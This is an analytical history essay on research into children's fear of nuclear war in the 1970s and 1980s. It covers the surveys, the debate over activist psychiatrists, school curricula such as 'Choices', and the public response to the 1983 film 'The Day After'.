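Research on children nearly stopped when public attention faded, and resumed in the late 1970s. Between 1978 and 1980 the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 high school students in three cities. The first group wrote short essays answering questions such as what the word "nuclear" brought to mind. One student answered "Stars, planets, space, darkness", and another thought of "the world's final demise".

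Beardslee (1986) later called these findings preliminary in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*. The students were not a systematic sample. They could tell from the questions what the researchers were interested in, and nobody asked them how nuclear war compared with their other worries. One question asked how the threat had affected them, which presupposed that it had. Still, the two psychiatrists had only wanted to find out whether nuclear war was an issue for teenagers at all, and the study was good enough for that.

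### Larger and better samples

The best American evidence comes from Jerald Bachman and his colleagues at the University of Michigan, who surveyed high school seniors every spring on many subjects. From 1976 to 1982 they questioned between 16,662 and 18,924 seniors a year in a nationally representative sample of about 130 schools. They asked how often students worried about various national problems, including the chance of nuclear war. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2 percent in 1976 to 31.2 percent in 1982, while the share who never worried about it fell from 19.9 to 4.6 percent. Girls' answers changed similarly.

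The students' beliefs changed less than their worry. The share of boys who thought nuclear or biological weapons would probably wipe out mankind in their lifetime rose from 23.1 to 35.3 percent, and the share of girls from 20.2 to 36.0 percent. Among boys, frequent worry more than quadrupled, while this belief grew by about half. This resembles Fiske's finding that adults' beliefs about nuclear war were steadier than their attention to it. Most seniors in 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

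Students' worry later faded. According to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* (1996), 69.4 percent of seniors worried about nuclear war often or sometimes in 1984. The figure was 52.4 percent in 1989, 41.5 percent in 1991 and 21.6 percent in 1996. Only part of each class answered this question, but about 3,300 students did in 1984, far too many for chance to explain such a large decline. Much of the decline came before the Soviet Union broke up, while relations between the superpowers were improving and both still had enormous arsenals.

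These surveys also offer evidence on whether children's fear depended on class. Seniors who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46 percent of Black seniors expected mankind's annihilation in their lifetime, compared with 34 percent of white seniors. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* (Sheffet, Zutz and colleagues, 1988) reports a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey, in which students from all economic backgrounds gave similar answers. The surveys don't support the psychiatrist Robert Coles's conclusion, drawn from his own interviews, that it was mainly the children of upper-class activists who were deeply concerned. Poor children in Escalona's study probably mentioned war less because they had more urgent things to write about, or found it harder to write long answers.

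Bachman's question did not show how nuclear war compared with the ordinary worries of adolescence. To find out, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 students aged 11 to 19 in San Jose and Los Angeles a list of 20 worries that included nuclear war, in May 1983. The death of a parent ranked first, bad grades second and nuclear war third, with 58 percent worried or very worried about it. When the students picked their five biggest worries, nuclear war came second, ahead of grades. A second sample of 250 students from southern California gave similar results, but neither sample included students from outside the state.

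In Finland, Tytti Solantaus and colleagues surveyed 6,851 people aged 12 to 18 by mail, with a response rate of 81 percent. The questionnaire had 108 items, mostly about health, exercise and family life, which should have kept respondents from guessing what the researchers were after. It also contained eight questions about war, which someone filling it in at home could have read before naming their fears. When asked for their three main fears, 81 percent named war, far more than named anything else. Only about a third named peace among their three main hopes, which more often concerned work.

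Almost all of this research concerned teenagers. *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, a review of the field, notes that few studies dealt with young children. For those under 11, Beardslee could cite only videotaped classroom discussions, clinical cases and the work of primary school teachers. These show that some young children worried about nuclear war, but not how many.

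### How the question changes the answer

The psychiatrist Daniel Offer and his colleagues interviewed 356 high school juniors in the Chicago area in 1983 and 1984. When asked a general question about the world's problems, only about one-fifth of the students brought up nuclear issues, a category that included nuclear energy. Yet at about the same time, 58 percent of the California students who saw nuclear war on a list said it worried them.

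Both results can be right, because Offer's question measured the salience of nuclear war, while the list measured how students felt once reminded of it. A girl who has not thought about nuclear war for a month can honestly mark "very worried" when she sees it on a list. The death of a parent came first on the same list, though most of those students presumably did not worry about it constantly.

The wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the Chicago and California students also differed in age and location. In a 1984 study, more than a thousand students in six Toronto schools answered both kinds of question. When they named their three greatest worries in their own words, 51 percent mentioned war or peace. When they rated a list of nine worries, 63 percent called nuclear war very important. That gap is much smaller than the one between Chicago and California.

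Open questions also differ from one another. The Finns had three chances to mention war, and any kind of war counted. They were naming fears for their own future, in a country that has a long border with Russia and had fought the Soviet Union within their grandparents' memory. An American teenager asked about the world's problems could have named hunger or pollution and still been afraid of nuclear war.

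Questions about frequency probably best show how much the fear intruded on daily life. In Toronto, 8 percent felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day, and 24 percent felt it at least once or twice a week. In a Swedish study of 917 students aged 13 to 15, 24 percent thought about nuclear war at least once a week, though 42 percent had picked it as their greatest worry. So perhaps a quarter of teenagers in these countries thought about nuclear war every week in the early 1980s, while well over half would call it a worry if asked.

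Interviews could make the fear sound more constant than this. Beardslee helped to interview 31 Boston-area teenagers, who all said that nuclear weapons affected their lives every day. A few had decided not to have children, and one spoke of the feeling that "at any minute there goes the bomb". They were probably sincere, but people who agree to talk at length about nuclear war are likely to find a lot to say about it.

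Questions about whether a war would happen have the same problem. In a 1984 Gallup poll of 514 American teenagers, 51 percent thought it somewhat likely that a nuclear war would start in their lifetime and 15 percent thought it very likely, or 66 percent in all. In New Jersey, only about a quarter of students expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. Calling a war "somewhat likely" is a weaker claim than expecting one. Lyons (2003), in *Teen Views on War, Military Service*, reports that 66 percent of teenagers again called nuclear war likely in 2003, long after the Cold War, when terrorism and a possible war with Iraq were in the news. This does not show that they were as frightened as teenagers in 1984.

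### Worried but hopeful

In California, the students most worried about nuclear war scored better than the others on self-esteem and adjustment. They had talked more with their parents about nuclear war and were more hopeful that someone could prevent it. In Toronto, the students who felt fear almost every day thought more about their own future than the rest, and were more likely to believe they could influence politics. In Finland, children who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it. The researchers had mostly expected the worried children to be the troubled ones.

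A study of Soviet children found a similar mix of worry and hope. The American psychiatrist Eric Chivian and his colleagues, working with Soviet physicians, visited two summer camps in 1983, interviewed about 50 children and collected 293 questionnaires. Nuclear war was the children's greatest worry, and almost 90 percent found the prospect disturbing or very disturbing. Yet 75 percent thought people could prevent it, while 25 percent of the American students Chivian used for comparison thought so. The Soviet children were also less hopeful than the Americans about surviving a nuclear war.

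We can learn little about Soviet children in general from these answers. One camp was for the children of airport workers, and the other was for children whom officials had picked for their grades, athletic ability or good citizenship. Almost all of them had taken part in official peace education. They may have been repeating a lesson when they said that war was terrible and that people could prevent it, though they could also have believed it. Translation makes the comparison with American answers even less reliable.

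The California and Toronto results are harder to explain away, but they do not show that worrying is good for children. Children who get on well with their parents may be both better adjusted and more likely to hear about world affairs from them. Escalona's remark about "room" suggests another explanation, since a boy who is failing at school or afraid of a gang has less attention left for nuclear war. Hope may also make a danger easier to think about, and hopeful adults had reported more distress too.

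Other studies had less positive results. In Chicago, students who raised nuclear issues coped no better or worse than other students, and were no more likely to use drugs or break the law. *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war* (Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger, 1987) studied 270 Midwestern adolescents and found that those who felt most threatened were more pessimistic about the world's future and their own.

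Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman made sense of this disagreement by using the national surveys of seniors to separate two things that other researchers had combined as "nuclear anxiety" (described in Powell, 2023, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*). Nuclear concern meant worrying often about the risk of nuclear war, while nuclear despair meant believing that annihilation was likely and that the human race would probably not survive. The two were almost unrelated, so students who worried a lot were about as likely as other students to have given up hope.

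*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* links concern with an interest in government, a sense of political efficacy and worry about other social issues. Concerned students also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so they were not simply pacifists. Despair went with low self-esteem, political alienation, bad behavior and signs of poor mental health. The difference between concern and despair would explain why the California worriers seemed to be doing well while the threatened Midwesterners did not. Goldenring and Doctor asked how much students worried, whereas Rudoy and his colleagues were interested in whether students thought nuclear war was imminent and unsurvivable.

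Diamond and Bachman's distinction does not show whether despair or feelings of worthlessness came first. A teenager who already feels worthless may find it easy to believe that the world is finished. Their measure of despair also included a prediction about humanity that could be correct, so a high score was not by itself a symptom.

In the Toronto study, the students who reported no fear were the most helpless and the least interested in planning for their future. The researchers suggested that these students too might be at high risk of difficulties. They may be right, but their interpretation, like Lifton's theory, leaves no answer that would clearly count as healthy. A simpler reading is that these students felt they had little influence over anything, including the bomb.

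Many children kept their thoughts about nuclear war to themselves. In California, 51 percent had never talked about it with their parents, and another 39 percent had done so only a few times. They had learned most of what they knew from television, newspapers and school. Beardslee concluded that the children were alone with their fears and needed adults who would listen and teach them about the subject. This was sensible advice for frightened children, but nobody had shown that talking to adults reduced their fear. The California children who worried most had also talked to their parents most.

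### Was there lasting harm?

In 1986 Beardslee wrote that no study had shown the threat of nuclear war to cause serious mental illness in children or adolescents, but that no large study had tried to find out whether it did. Psychiatrists had described individual patients. Of the Toronto students, 16 percent said they had sought counseling at school for worries about nuclear war. That figure is surprisingly high, twice the share who felt afraid almost every day, so some students may have counted an informal talk with a teacher as counseling.

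There was some evidence against Escalona's fear that teenagers would lose their reasons for growing up. According to *Some Recent Trends in the Aspirations, Concerns, and Behaviors*, most American seniors in the classes of 1975 to 1984 planned and hoped for marriage, children and a comfortable life, even as worry about nuclear war rose steeply. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* found that young people tended to decide that nuclear war was not imminent rather than become fatalistic about it. About half of the teenagers in the Gallup poll said the possibility of nuclear war had influenced their plans, but the poll did not establish what they would otherwise have done.

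To find lasting harm, researchers had to question the same people again years later. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) knew of no published study that had done this before their own, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*. In the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, they gave students in ten Finnish high schools a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how often the students had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. About half of the students agreed to a follow-up, and in 1995 they took the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test that covers strain, depression, sleeplessness and loss of confidence. The researchers counted a score of 5 or more as a common mental disorder. They excluded 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier and analyzed the remaining 626.

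Of those who had not feared nuclear war at all, 24 percent had a high score in 1995. The figure was 32 percent for those who had feared it less than once a week and 42 percent for those who had feared it at least weekly. The researchers then adjusted for trait anxiety, meaning a general tendency to be anxious, and for immature ways of coping, such as denial and acting out. After that, the odds of a high score were still about twice as high in the weekly group as in the group with no fear. (Odds are the number of people with a high score divided by the number without one, so doubled odds do not mean a doubled risk. Before the adjustment, the risk itself was about three-quarters higher.)

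This is better evidence of harm than anything from the 1980s, because the fear came years before the high scores. But the researchers did not give the students the same test in 1990. Some students may already have been distressed without seeing a professional, and distress could have caused both their fear of war and their later scores. Poikolainen and colleagues argue that other causes probably do not explain much, because adjusting for the ones they measured changed the result only a little. But they could not adjust for causes they did not measure, and a single questionnaire measures general anxiety imperfectly. Despite the paper's title, they accept in their conclusion that fear of nuclear war may be only a sign of an underlying vulnerability.

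If weekly fear caused the entire difference between that group and the group with no fear, it would account for about 25 of the 194 high scores. The test also picks up a lot of mild trouble, since 36 percent of the women and 22 percent of the men scored 5 or more. The study is therefore consistent with limited harm or none. It would help to know whether students who often feared something else, such as a serious illness, had equally high scores later.

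Surveys taken after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 found similar links in adults. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults that March and found that probable depression was more common among people who feared nuclear war. Fear of conventional war had about the same association with depression, which suggests that the link was not specific to nuclear war. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found that Czech university students who feared nuclear war also had higher depression and anxiety scores. These surveys cannot show whether the fear or the symptoms came first, and depressed people may simply fear more things.

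The longest follow-up, Boehnke and Wong's (2011) *Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness*, used a German study that began in 1985 with children of about 14 and surveyed them seven times over 21 years. Among those who had seen the threat of nuclear war as high, the ones who had stayed out of the peace movement had worse mental health in their mid-thirties than the activists did. Boehnke and Wong take this to mean that failing to act against a perceived threat is a long-term risk to mental health. Activism may well have given frightened teenagers friends and a sense of purpose. But the activists already had fewer worries about their own lives in 1985, so they might have become happier adults even without activism.

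## The dispute over psychiatrists as activists

Several researchers who studied children's fear of nuclear war were also campaigning against nuclear weapons. John Mack, who with Beardslee ran one of the first surveys, testified to Congress, urged fellow therapists to speak out, and wrote the opening of a school course on nuclear war. Critics accused him and his colleagues of doing poor research, doing it for political ends, and frightening the children they wanted to help. Critics often made these accusations together, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

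### Doctors join the campaign

Boston doctors founded Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1961 and began by describing what a nuclear attack would do to their city. Some psychiatrists and psychologists also took up the cause. Jerome Frank, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote a book on the psychology of war and peace. In 1963 Escalona told a professional meeting that if nuclear war was a real possibility, it was trivial to dwell on the psychology of the threat. She compared this to "reassuring the children instead of putting out the fire" when the house was burning. She thought her profession's first duty was social action to prevent a war.

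The doctors' interest faded along with the public's and returned in the late 1970s. In 1977 the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological effects of "nuclear developments", which included power plants as well as weapons. The psychiatrist Rita Rogers chaired the task force, and Mack and Beardslee surveyed students as part of its work. It published its report in 1982. Helen Caldicott, the pediatrician famous for her "bombing runs", revived Physicians for Social Responsibility and became its best-known speaker.

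In 1980 American and Soviet doctors, led by the cardiologists Bernard Lown and Yevgeny Chazov, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. *Splitting Atomic Minds* (Proctor, 2024) describes psychiatrists and psychologists as central to the doctors' campaigns in the 1980s. They spoke about the mental toll of living with the nuclear threat as well as the toll of a nuclear war.

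### A disaster no hospital could treat

The doctors began their case with the expected number of casualties. According to The Harvard Crimson, Herbert Abrams of Harvard Medical School concluded that fewer than half of Americans would survive the blast and heat of a full-scale nuclear war, which would also destroy 80 percent of the medical resources for treating the injured. The Harvard Crimson's *Arms and the Mind* describes a hypothetical one-megaton bomb over Boston, after which an injured person would wait 26 days to see a doctor for five minutes. At five minutes per patient, a doctor working sixteen hours a day would see 192 patients a day, so a 26-day wait implies about 5,000 injured people for every working doctor.

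When doctors cannot treat a condition, they try to prevent it. They campaign against smoking and for seat belts, and few people think this falls outside medicine. Doctors who knew that hospitals would be nearly useless after a nuclear attack, and kept quiet while officials talked about surviving one, could fairly be called negligent.

The psychiatrists also argued that children learned about nuclear war, mostly from television, whether or not adults mentioned it, so adults could only decide whether to leave them alone with that knowledge. Ross (1984), in *Talking with your kids about war*, told parents that adults mostly push the fear out of their awareness and that children are less able to do this. Mack complained that adults had offered young people little except "unconvincing reassurances".

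Doctors can tell people to quit smoking because they have good evidence that quitting prevents disease. The argument about prevention has a gap because they had no comparable evidence about what prevents nuclear war. Reagan's officials also said they wanted to prevent one, through deterrence, and a frightening estimate of casualties supports deterrence about as well as it supports a freeze. The doctors were worth listening to on burns, radiation sickness, and whether civil defense plans for hospitals made sense, but their expertise did not extend to how many missiles to build.

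### Children before Congress

The House Select Committee on Children, Youth, and Families held a hearing on children's fears of war on September 20, 1983. Mirga (1983), in *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears*, describes a packed room and three young witnesses. Ursell Austin, a 16-year-old from Oakland, had come across a television program about Hiroshima. Her schools had never discussed the subject, and she thought the teachers might have been afraid to. She now thought about the bomb almost every day and wondered whether she should have children. Jessica Fiedler, an 11-year-old from Iowa, said that people should do something about nuclear war instead of worrying so much, but that she was still scared.

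Republicans on the committee called the hearing political. Thomas Bliley of Virginia said that if the Democrats were serious, they would also have looked at teaching materials with "vivid pictures guaranteed to keep your children awake at night."

Mack testified that fears like these were not uncommon. He cited Bachman's national surveys, in which the share of high school seniors who expected humanity's annihilation in their lifetime rose by 61 percent, from a little over a fifth to a little over a third. He also cited the task force's survey, in which about half of the high school students said that nuclear developments had affected their thoughts about marriage and their plans for the future. That survey was much weaker evidence, since Mack and Beardslee had not sampled students systematically. At the same hearing, a researcher from Tufts University ridiculed the attention to nuclear war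 at the expense of children's other worries.

Onion (2014) helps explain why the children's testimony was so powerful. Victorian advice-givers had told parents to treat fear as an obstacle that builds character, but by the twentieth century parents were supposed to prevent it. The nuclear threat was also real, unlike the boogeyman, and adults had created it. A parent in the hearing room might well have felt guilty. But the children could tell Congress only that they were afraid, and a member who thought a freeze would make war more likely could sympathize with them and still vote against it.

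### The critics

In "Terrorizing Children", an April 1985 article in the magazine Commentary, the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn attacked the research. According to André Ryerson, who later wrote about peace education in the same magazine, they argued that most of the studies were by amateurs at survey work, and that even the others combined "methodological shoddiness with overt political purpose." Finn soon joined Reagan's Department of Education. The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, in *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, quotes Finn's objection to "the displacement of learning and cognitive growth by political activity".

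Robert Coles was harder to dismiss as a political opponent because he was a child psychiatrist at Harvard and as prominent as anyone he criticized. In a speech to scientists at Los Alamos, he complained that reporters and some social scientists interviewed children the morning after a television drama about nuclear war, heard that they were frightened and believed them. He wanted to know which children were frightened, where they lived and "who doesn't give a damn about the nuclear bomb".

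He told The Harvard Crimson that he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each and another 200 about five times each. Pueblo children in New Mexico were more concerned with their distrust of the "Anglo World" than with nuclear weapons. Black children in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked about drugs, drink and a future without work. He found real fear of the bomb among some well-off children, but concluded that it was largely limited to those whose parents were active in the antinuclear movement.

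### How weak was the research?

Much of the research was weak, and some of the researchers admitted this. In a medical journal, Mack and Beardslee warned of possible "researcher bias" in their own survey. Other surveys were cruder. In 1982 Educators for Social Responsibility, a teachers' group opposed to the arms race, collected thousands of similar questionnaires at a "Day of Dialogue". A high school senior near Boston surveyed 950 of his schoolmates. Adelson and Finn's remark about amateurs was fair when applied to surveys like these.

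The criticism was not fair to Bachman, who collected his national data on nuclear war as part of a study of what young people thought of the military and the draft. The critics were right that the researchers had not shown lasting harm, but wrong if they meant that nobody had good evidence of fear of nuclear war.

Coles's own method had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. His figures add up to between 3,500 and 4,000 conversations, far more than anyone else had attempted. If a boy never brings up the bomb in 25 conversations, it probably isn't troubling him much. But Beardslee replied that Coles's written account left out how he had found the children, how many he had interviewed and how he had chosen the ones he described. Coles gave the Crimson the numbers, but these do not solve the problem of selection, because an interviewer can know 300 children very well without knowing what share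 of American children resemble them.

Beardslee also cited Bachman's figures on race and college plans against Coles's claim about class. These figures only partly address the claim, because they concern the expectation of annihilation, whereas Coles was talking about worry.

Two other studies that Beardslee reviews more directly test Coles's view that deep fear of nuclear war was found mainly among the children of well-off activists. In Toronto, the students who felt afraid almost every day tended to come from poorer families than the rest, and their parents were no more likely to have been activists. In Chicago, the students who brought up nuclear issues did not differ from the others in race or class. Escalona's results for poor children are the best support for Coles's view, but on the whole the evidence does not support it.

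### Political purpose

The psychiatrists had a political purpose, and most were open about it. This is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't make their results wrong. Their critics had political purposes too. Chazov, the Soviet co-founder of the international physicians' group, was a senior official who had signed a 1973 letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Opponents of the group's Nobel award raised this at the time. His record was a good reason to doubt that he would ever criticize Soviet weapons in public, but not to doubt factual claims such as the number of burn beds in Boston.

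Researchers' politics matter more if they led them to claim more than they knew, and Mack overclaimed at least once. He wrote the opening of *Choices*, a junior high school course that the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, published in 1983. In it he says that recent studies "demonstrate" that the arms race had "a significantly adverse impact on the emotional lives of young people." The studies showed only that many young people said they were worried. Mack himself urged caution about the findings in an interview with The Harvard Crimson.

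The course itself had worse problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of American nuclear policy, wrote it, and Ryerson examined its lessons. In one exercise, students divided twenty tokens among parts of the national budget, then saw the supposedly real division, which gave defense nine. Ryerson put defense at between 26 and 29 percent of federal spending, or five to six tokens. A fact sheet listed the Soviet Union's enormous losses in war but left out the people its own government had killed.

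The course also taught, as scientific fact, that once the hundredth monkey on a Japanese island had learned to wash sweet potatoes, the knowledge spread from mind to mind to almost all the others. The lesson was that one more student's awareness might be enough to prevent nuclear war. The monkeys did learn to wash their food, but the rest is fantasy, and it's hard to see how an organization of scientists let this into the course.

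Ryerson was less careful with an exercise he disliked called the Dollar Game. Two teams bid for a dollar bill, and both have to pay what they bid. Ryerson took this as a lesson against free enterprise and pointed out that companies that cooperated on bids would be breaking the law. But economists know the game as the dollar auction, and it is a reasonable model of an arms race. Suppose one team has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. If the first team stops, it loses 95 cents. If it bids $1.05 and wins, it loses only 5 cents, so it has a reason to continue. The other team then has the same reason to raise its bid. Bids can easily pass a dollar, although both teams would have done better to stop early. People could disagree about whether the Cold War worked this way, but a thirteen-year-old could learn something from the game.

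### Did the activists frighten the children?

Ryerson warned that lessons about nuclear war might be "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes*, a 1984 column, went further and called the freeze movement "the real culprit". The columnist noted that worry had risen in Bachman's surveys and thought that Reagan's policies differed little from President Carter's. In his view, the big changes were the rise of the movement and the new television dramas about nuclear war.

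The dates mostly count against this. According to Beardslee, worry rose steadily from 1976, but Forsberg did not write the freeze proposal until 1980. Ryerson himself says the movement brought the subject into schools in the fall of 1982, after the seniors in that year's survey had graduated. Worry among seniors declined after 1984, although by the time Ryerson wrote, Oregon and several large cities required schools to teach about peace or nuclear war.

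The courses also reached too few children to explain a national change. Schlafly, who had no reason to understate the number, reports that teachers used *Choices* in probably 2,000 classrooms. At thirty students each, that is about 60,000 children, in a country where more than three million were born in a typical year. The wider movement got far more publicity than the courses and may well have added to children's fear from 1981 on. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may well have added to it too, as may the officials who talked about winning a nuclear war, whom even the Crisis columnist called irresponsible.

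Partisan Review (1985) claims that Mack publicly admitted his studies were prejudiced, because movies or parents had frightened the children he interviewed. It gives no source, and Mack and Beardslee's published caution about bias was much milder. Children frightened by a film are still afraid, so the cause would matter only to someone who wanted to use their fear as evidence about the arms race.

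Some of the lessons could still have harmed the children who took them. *Choices* starts with a picture of a mushroom cloud and a child's description of Hiroshima, and students then list their feelings in small groups. In a later lesson they draw circles on a map of their own city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. *Choices* also encouraged teachers to admit their own fears to the class. Some thirteen-year-olds probably went home more frightened. Schlafly quotes letters from children aged 10 to 12 whose teachers had assigned *Warday*, a novel about the aftermath of a nuclear war. One wrote, "I pray I am lucky and die." But she chose which letters to quote, and they do not show how the children felt before they read the book.

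The programs received very little testing. Beardslee could cite only preliminary evidence from the psychologist Richard Zweigenhaft that people responded positively to one of them, and they could have done so without becoming less afraid. Some activists reported that students were more depressed after courses on nuclear war than before. Schools could have tested the effect fairly easily by teaching the course to half of their classes in the fall and the other half in the spring, and comparing the two groups' worry and hopelessness at Christmas. In 1986 Beardslee was still asking for a systematic evaluation. The campaigners probably did not cause most of the fear they reported, but they had no good evidence that their lessons relieved it.

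### "You are in denial"

Many of the activist psychiatrists thought people who were not alarmed about nuclear weapons were in denial. Mack and Beardslee wrote that the lack of research on children's nuclear fears suggested that adults had made "a kind of compact with ourselves not to know." Rogers said the most common response to the task force's questions about nuclear war was "nothing", and she concluded that people had no emotional platform for such a large subject. Both interpretations are possible, but researchers may instead have thought the subject unimportant, and people may have said "nothing" because they had nothing to say.

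Hanna Segal, a London psychoanalyst, made the argument most elaborately in a 1985 paper, "Silence is the Real Crime". She thought people split their minds, so that one part knew nuclear war was likely while another refused to picture it. In *Psychoanalysis Taking Sides*, Borossa quotes her appeal to other analysts, whose knowledge of denial should help them overcome "apathy and self-deception in others and ourselves." Segal remembered that most analysts outside Germany had kept quiet about the Nazis. Proctor points out that she admitted that applying a diagnosis to whole nations was only an analogy. When she spoke in Hamburg, a hostile reporter from *Partisan Review* thought she expected the audience to accept the diagnosis "on faith" and act on it politically.

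Coles objected that this way of talking made calm people sound primitive and unworthy of respect. His complaint about manners is fair, but the psychiatrists' argument is also circular. To show that a calm man is in denial about nuclear war, a psychiatrist must first show that the danger is large enough to worry about, which depends on missiles, warning systems and the intentions of governments. Without that evidence, the man may simply have a different opinion about deterrence, and with it, the diagnosis adds nothing to the case for disarmament.

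A diagnosis of denial can be useful once people agree about the danger. A man who says that nuclear war is likely and would kill his family, but leaves the room whenever anyone mentions it, seems to be avoiding something. Knowing this might help his friends decide how to talk to him. Even then, avoidance may be sensible. Frank, who used the idea as much as anyone, called denial an appropriate protection against sources of anxiety that people cannot eliminate.

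The psychiatrists also diagnosed their opponents in government. Mack divided military planners into "unthinkables", who saw no point in planning for nuclear war, and "thinkables", who dealt with their terror of the weapons by planning to win. In *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, Frank (1986) attributed the arms race largely to leaders' will to power. He admitted that marches, articles and conferences had had "no appreciable impact" on it, and thought the reason might be partly psychological, because activists appealed to fear and compassion and officials dismissed such people as cowards and sentimentalists.

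Their opponents thus diagnosed the frightened people as the sick ones. Ryerson compared antinuclear schoolchildren to the hysterical girls of the Salem witch trials, who had absorbed adults' emotions and repeated them with the authority of innocents. Proctor quotes a letter from a worker in a British psychiatric hospital about a patient who had nightmares about nuclear war every night and could no longer carry on with her life. The worker thought the patient "knew the reality" and that others had labeled her mad for it. The patient may have been right about the danger and still have needed treatment. The Soviet authorities used the same argument with force in August 1982, when they put Sergei Batovrin, a founder of an independent peace group in Moscow, in a psychiatric hospital for about a month.

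The analysts' own behavior also fits poorly with the idea that silence means denial. When Segal's group met in Montreal in 1987, no more than two hundred people came, and Partisan Review (1987) suggests that analysts had lost interest because the superpowers were negotiating. The world still had nearly as many warheads as ever, so by Segal's reasoning the analysts who stayed away had gone back into denial. But they may just have thought war had become less likely.

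## The Day After, a television film seen by 100 million people

On Sunday, November 20, 1983, ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it. Activists hoped it would win the country over to the nuclear freeze, conservatives feared it would, and psychiatrists worried about its effect on viewers' minds. Because the date was known in advance, dozens of researchers were able to question people before and after the broadcast. They found that the film affected people's feelings for a few weeks but barely changed their opinions on nuclear policy.

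### A nuclear war in Kansas

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, got the idea after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. According to Overpeck, he wanted to show what would happen to "ordinary Americans", with no scenes in the president's bunker. ABC planned a four-hour miniseries, then cut it to a little over two hours.

The film begins with daily life around Kansas City and the college town of Lawrence. A farmer's daughter is about to get married, and a surgeon drives to Lawrence to teach. Meanwhile, a Soviet blockade of West Berlin turns into a war in Germany. American missiles launch from silos among the farms, and Soviet missiles arrive minutes later. Survivors lose their hair and teeth. Officials tell farmers to scrape the radioactive topsoil off their fields, and squatters kill the bride's father. In the last scene,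 the dying surgeon weeps in the ruins of his house. A closing notice warns viewers that a real attack would be worse.

ABC called the film apolitical, which was only partly true. The filmmakers turned down help from the Defense Department because it wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. They also removed a reference to the new American missiles bound for Western Europe. But the writer, Edward Hume, relied heavily on antinuclear sources, including a book by Helen Caldicott and a short film by Physicians for Social Responsibility. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar", apparently because members of the administration had described nuclear war as survivable.

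### Converts, panic or trauma

Freeze campaigners expected the film to win them converts, and one boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue." They organized viewing parties and coached local members for interviews. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programs around the time of the broadcast.

Conservatives were just as sure of the film's power. William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and the preacher Jerry Falwell called the film a preemptive strike against deterrence. Both sides assumed viewers would absorb the images and act on them.

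The White House took the film seriously too. Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022), a file of White House papers, includes a November 3 memo by an official, Kevin Hopkins, warning that the film "could have a significant effect on public opinion". He suggested that President Reagan give a five-minute televised speech just before the film, because speaking earlier in the week might enlarge the audience. In Hopkins's draft, Reagan would agree that nuclear war was horrifying, then point out that a freeze would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities. Hopkins also wrote an article advising conservatives not to mock the dialogue, attack ABC or deny that nuclear war was possible. He wanted them to concede that nobody could win such a war and to argue about how to prevent one. Reagan did not give the speech, but his officials later made much the same argument.

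Doctors and teachers mostly worried about psychological harm. The American Psychiatric Association and two pediatricians' associations issued warnings, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff. *Educators Issue ‘Parent Advisory’ On Post-Nuclear-War TV Program* (Currence, 1983) reports that the National Education Association sent the first "parent advisory" in its history, urging parents never to let children watch the film alone. Educators for Social Responsibility thought the film unsuitable for children under 12 and feared it might leave viewers with "feelings of powerlessness, depression, or despair".

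Both groups supported the freeze or the teaching of nuclear issues, and the National Education Association had just published *Choices*, the course that began with a mushroom cloud. The groups may have thought frightening material was safer in a classroom with a teacher than at home. Still, the warnings show that some antinuclear educators thought it could hurt children.

### The night of the broadcast

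The film had a rating of 46 and a share of 62, meaning that 46 percent of all homes with a television watched it, as did 62 percent of the homes where a set was on. ABC showed all the commercials before the missile attack.

Ted Koppel opened the live discussion that followed by assuring viewers that Lawrence and Kansas City were still there. Secretary of State George Shultz then said the film showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable", and that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them. The panel included two former officials who had managed the nuclear arsenal, Robert McNamara and Henry Kissinger, as well as the conservative writer William F. Buckley and the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel. Kissinger complained about making policies by "scaring ourselves to death." The astronomer Carl Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with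 gasoline, each worrying about who had more matches. Members of the studio audience, several of whom had taken notes during the film, asked questions for the last half hour.

The film did not cause the expected panic. Thousands of people telephoned the White House or ABC, but the hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet. "We anticipated a panic," said one operator near Washington, who thought people had been thoughtful instead. One child asked, "When is it supposed to be scary?" Some viewers were upset, including one in Houston who reported nearly fainting. Another child, a 10-year-old girl who seemed to be watching alone, called a television station.

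Researchers telephoned parents the night after the broadcast, and the parents said the film had not upset their children very much overall. Older children were more upset than younger ones, although the strongest warnings had been about the youngest. That makes sense if children were frightened because they understood what the nuclear flash meant.

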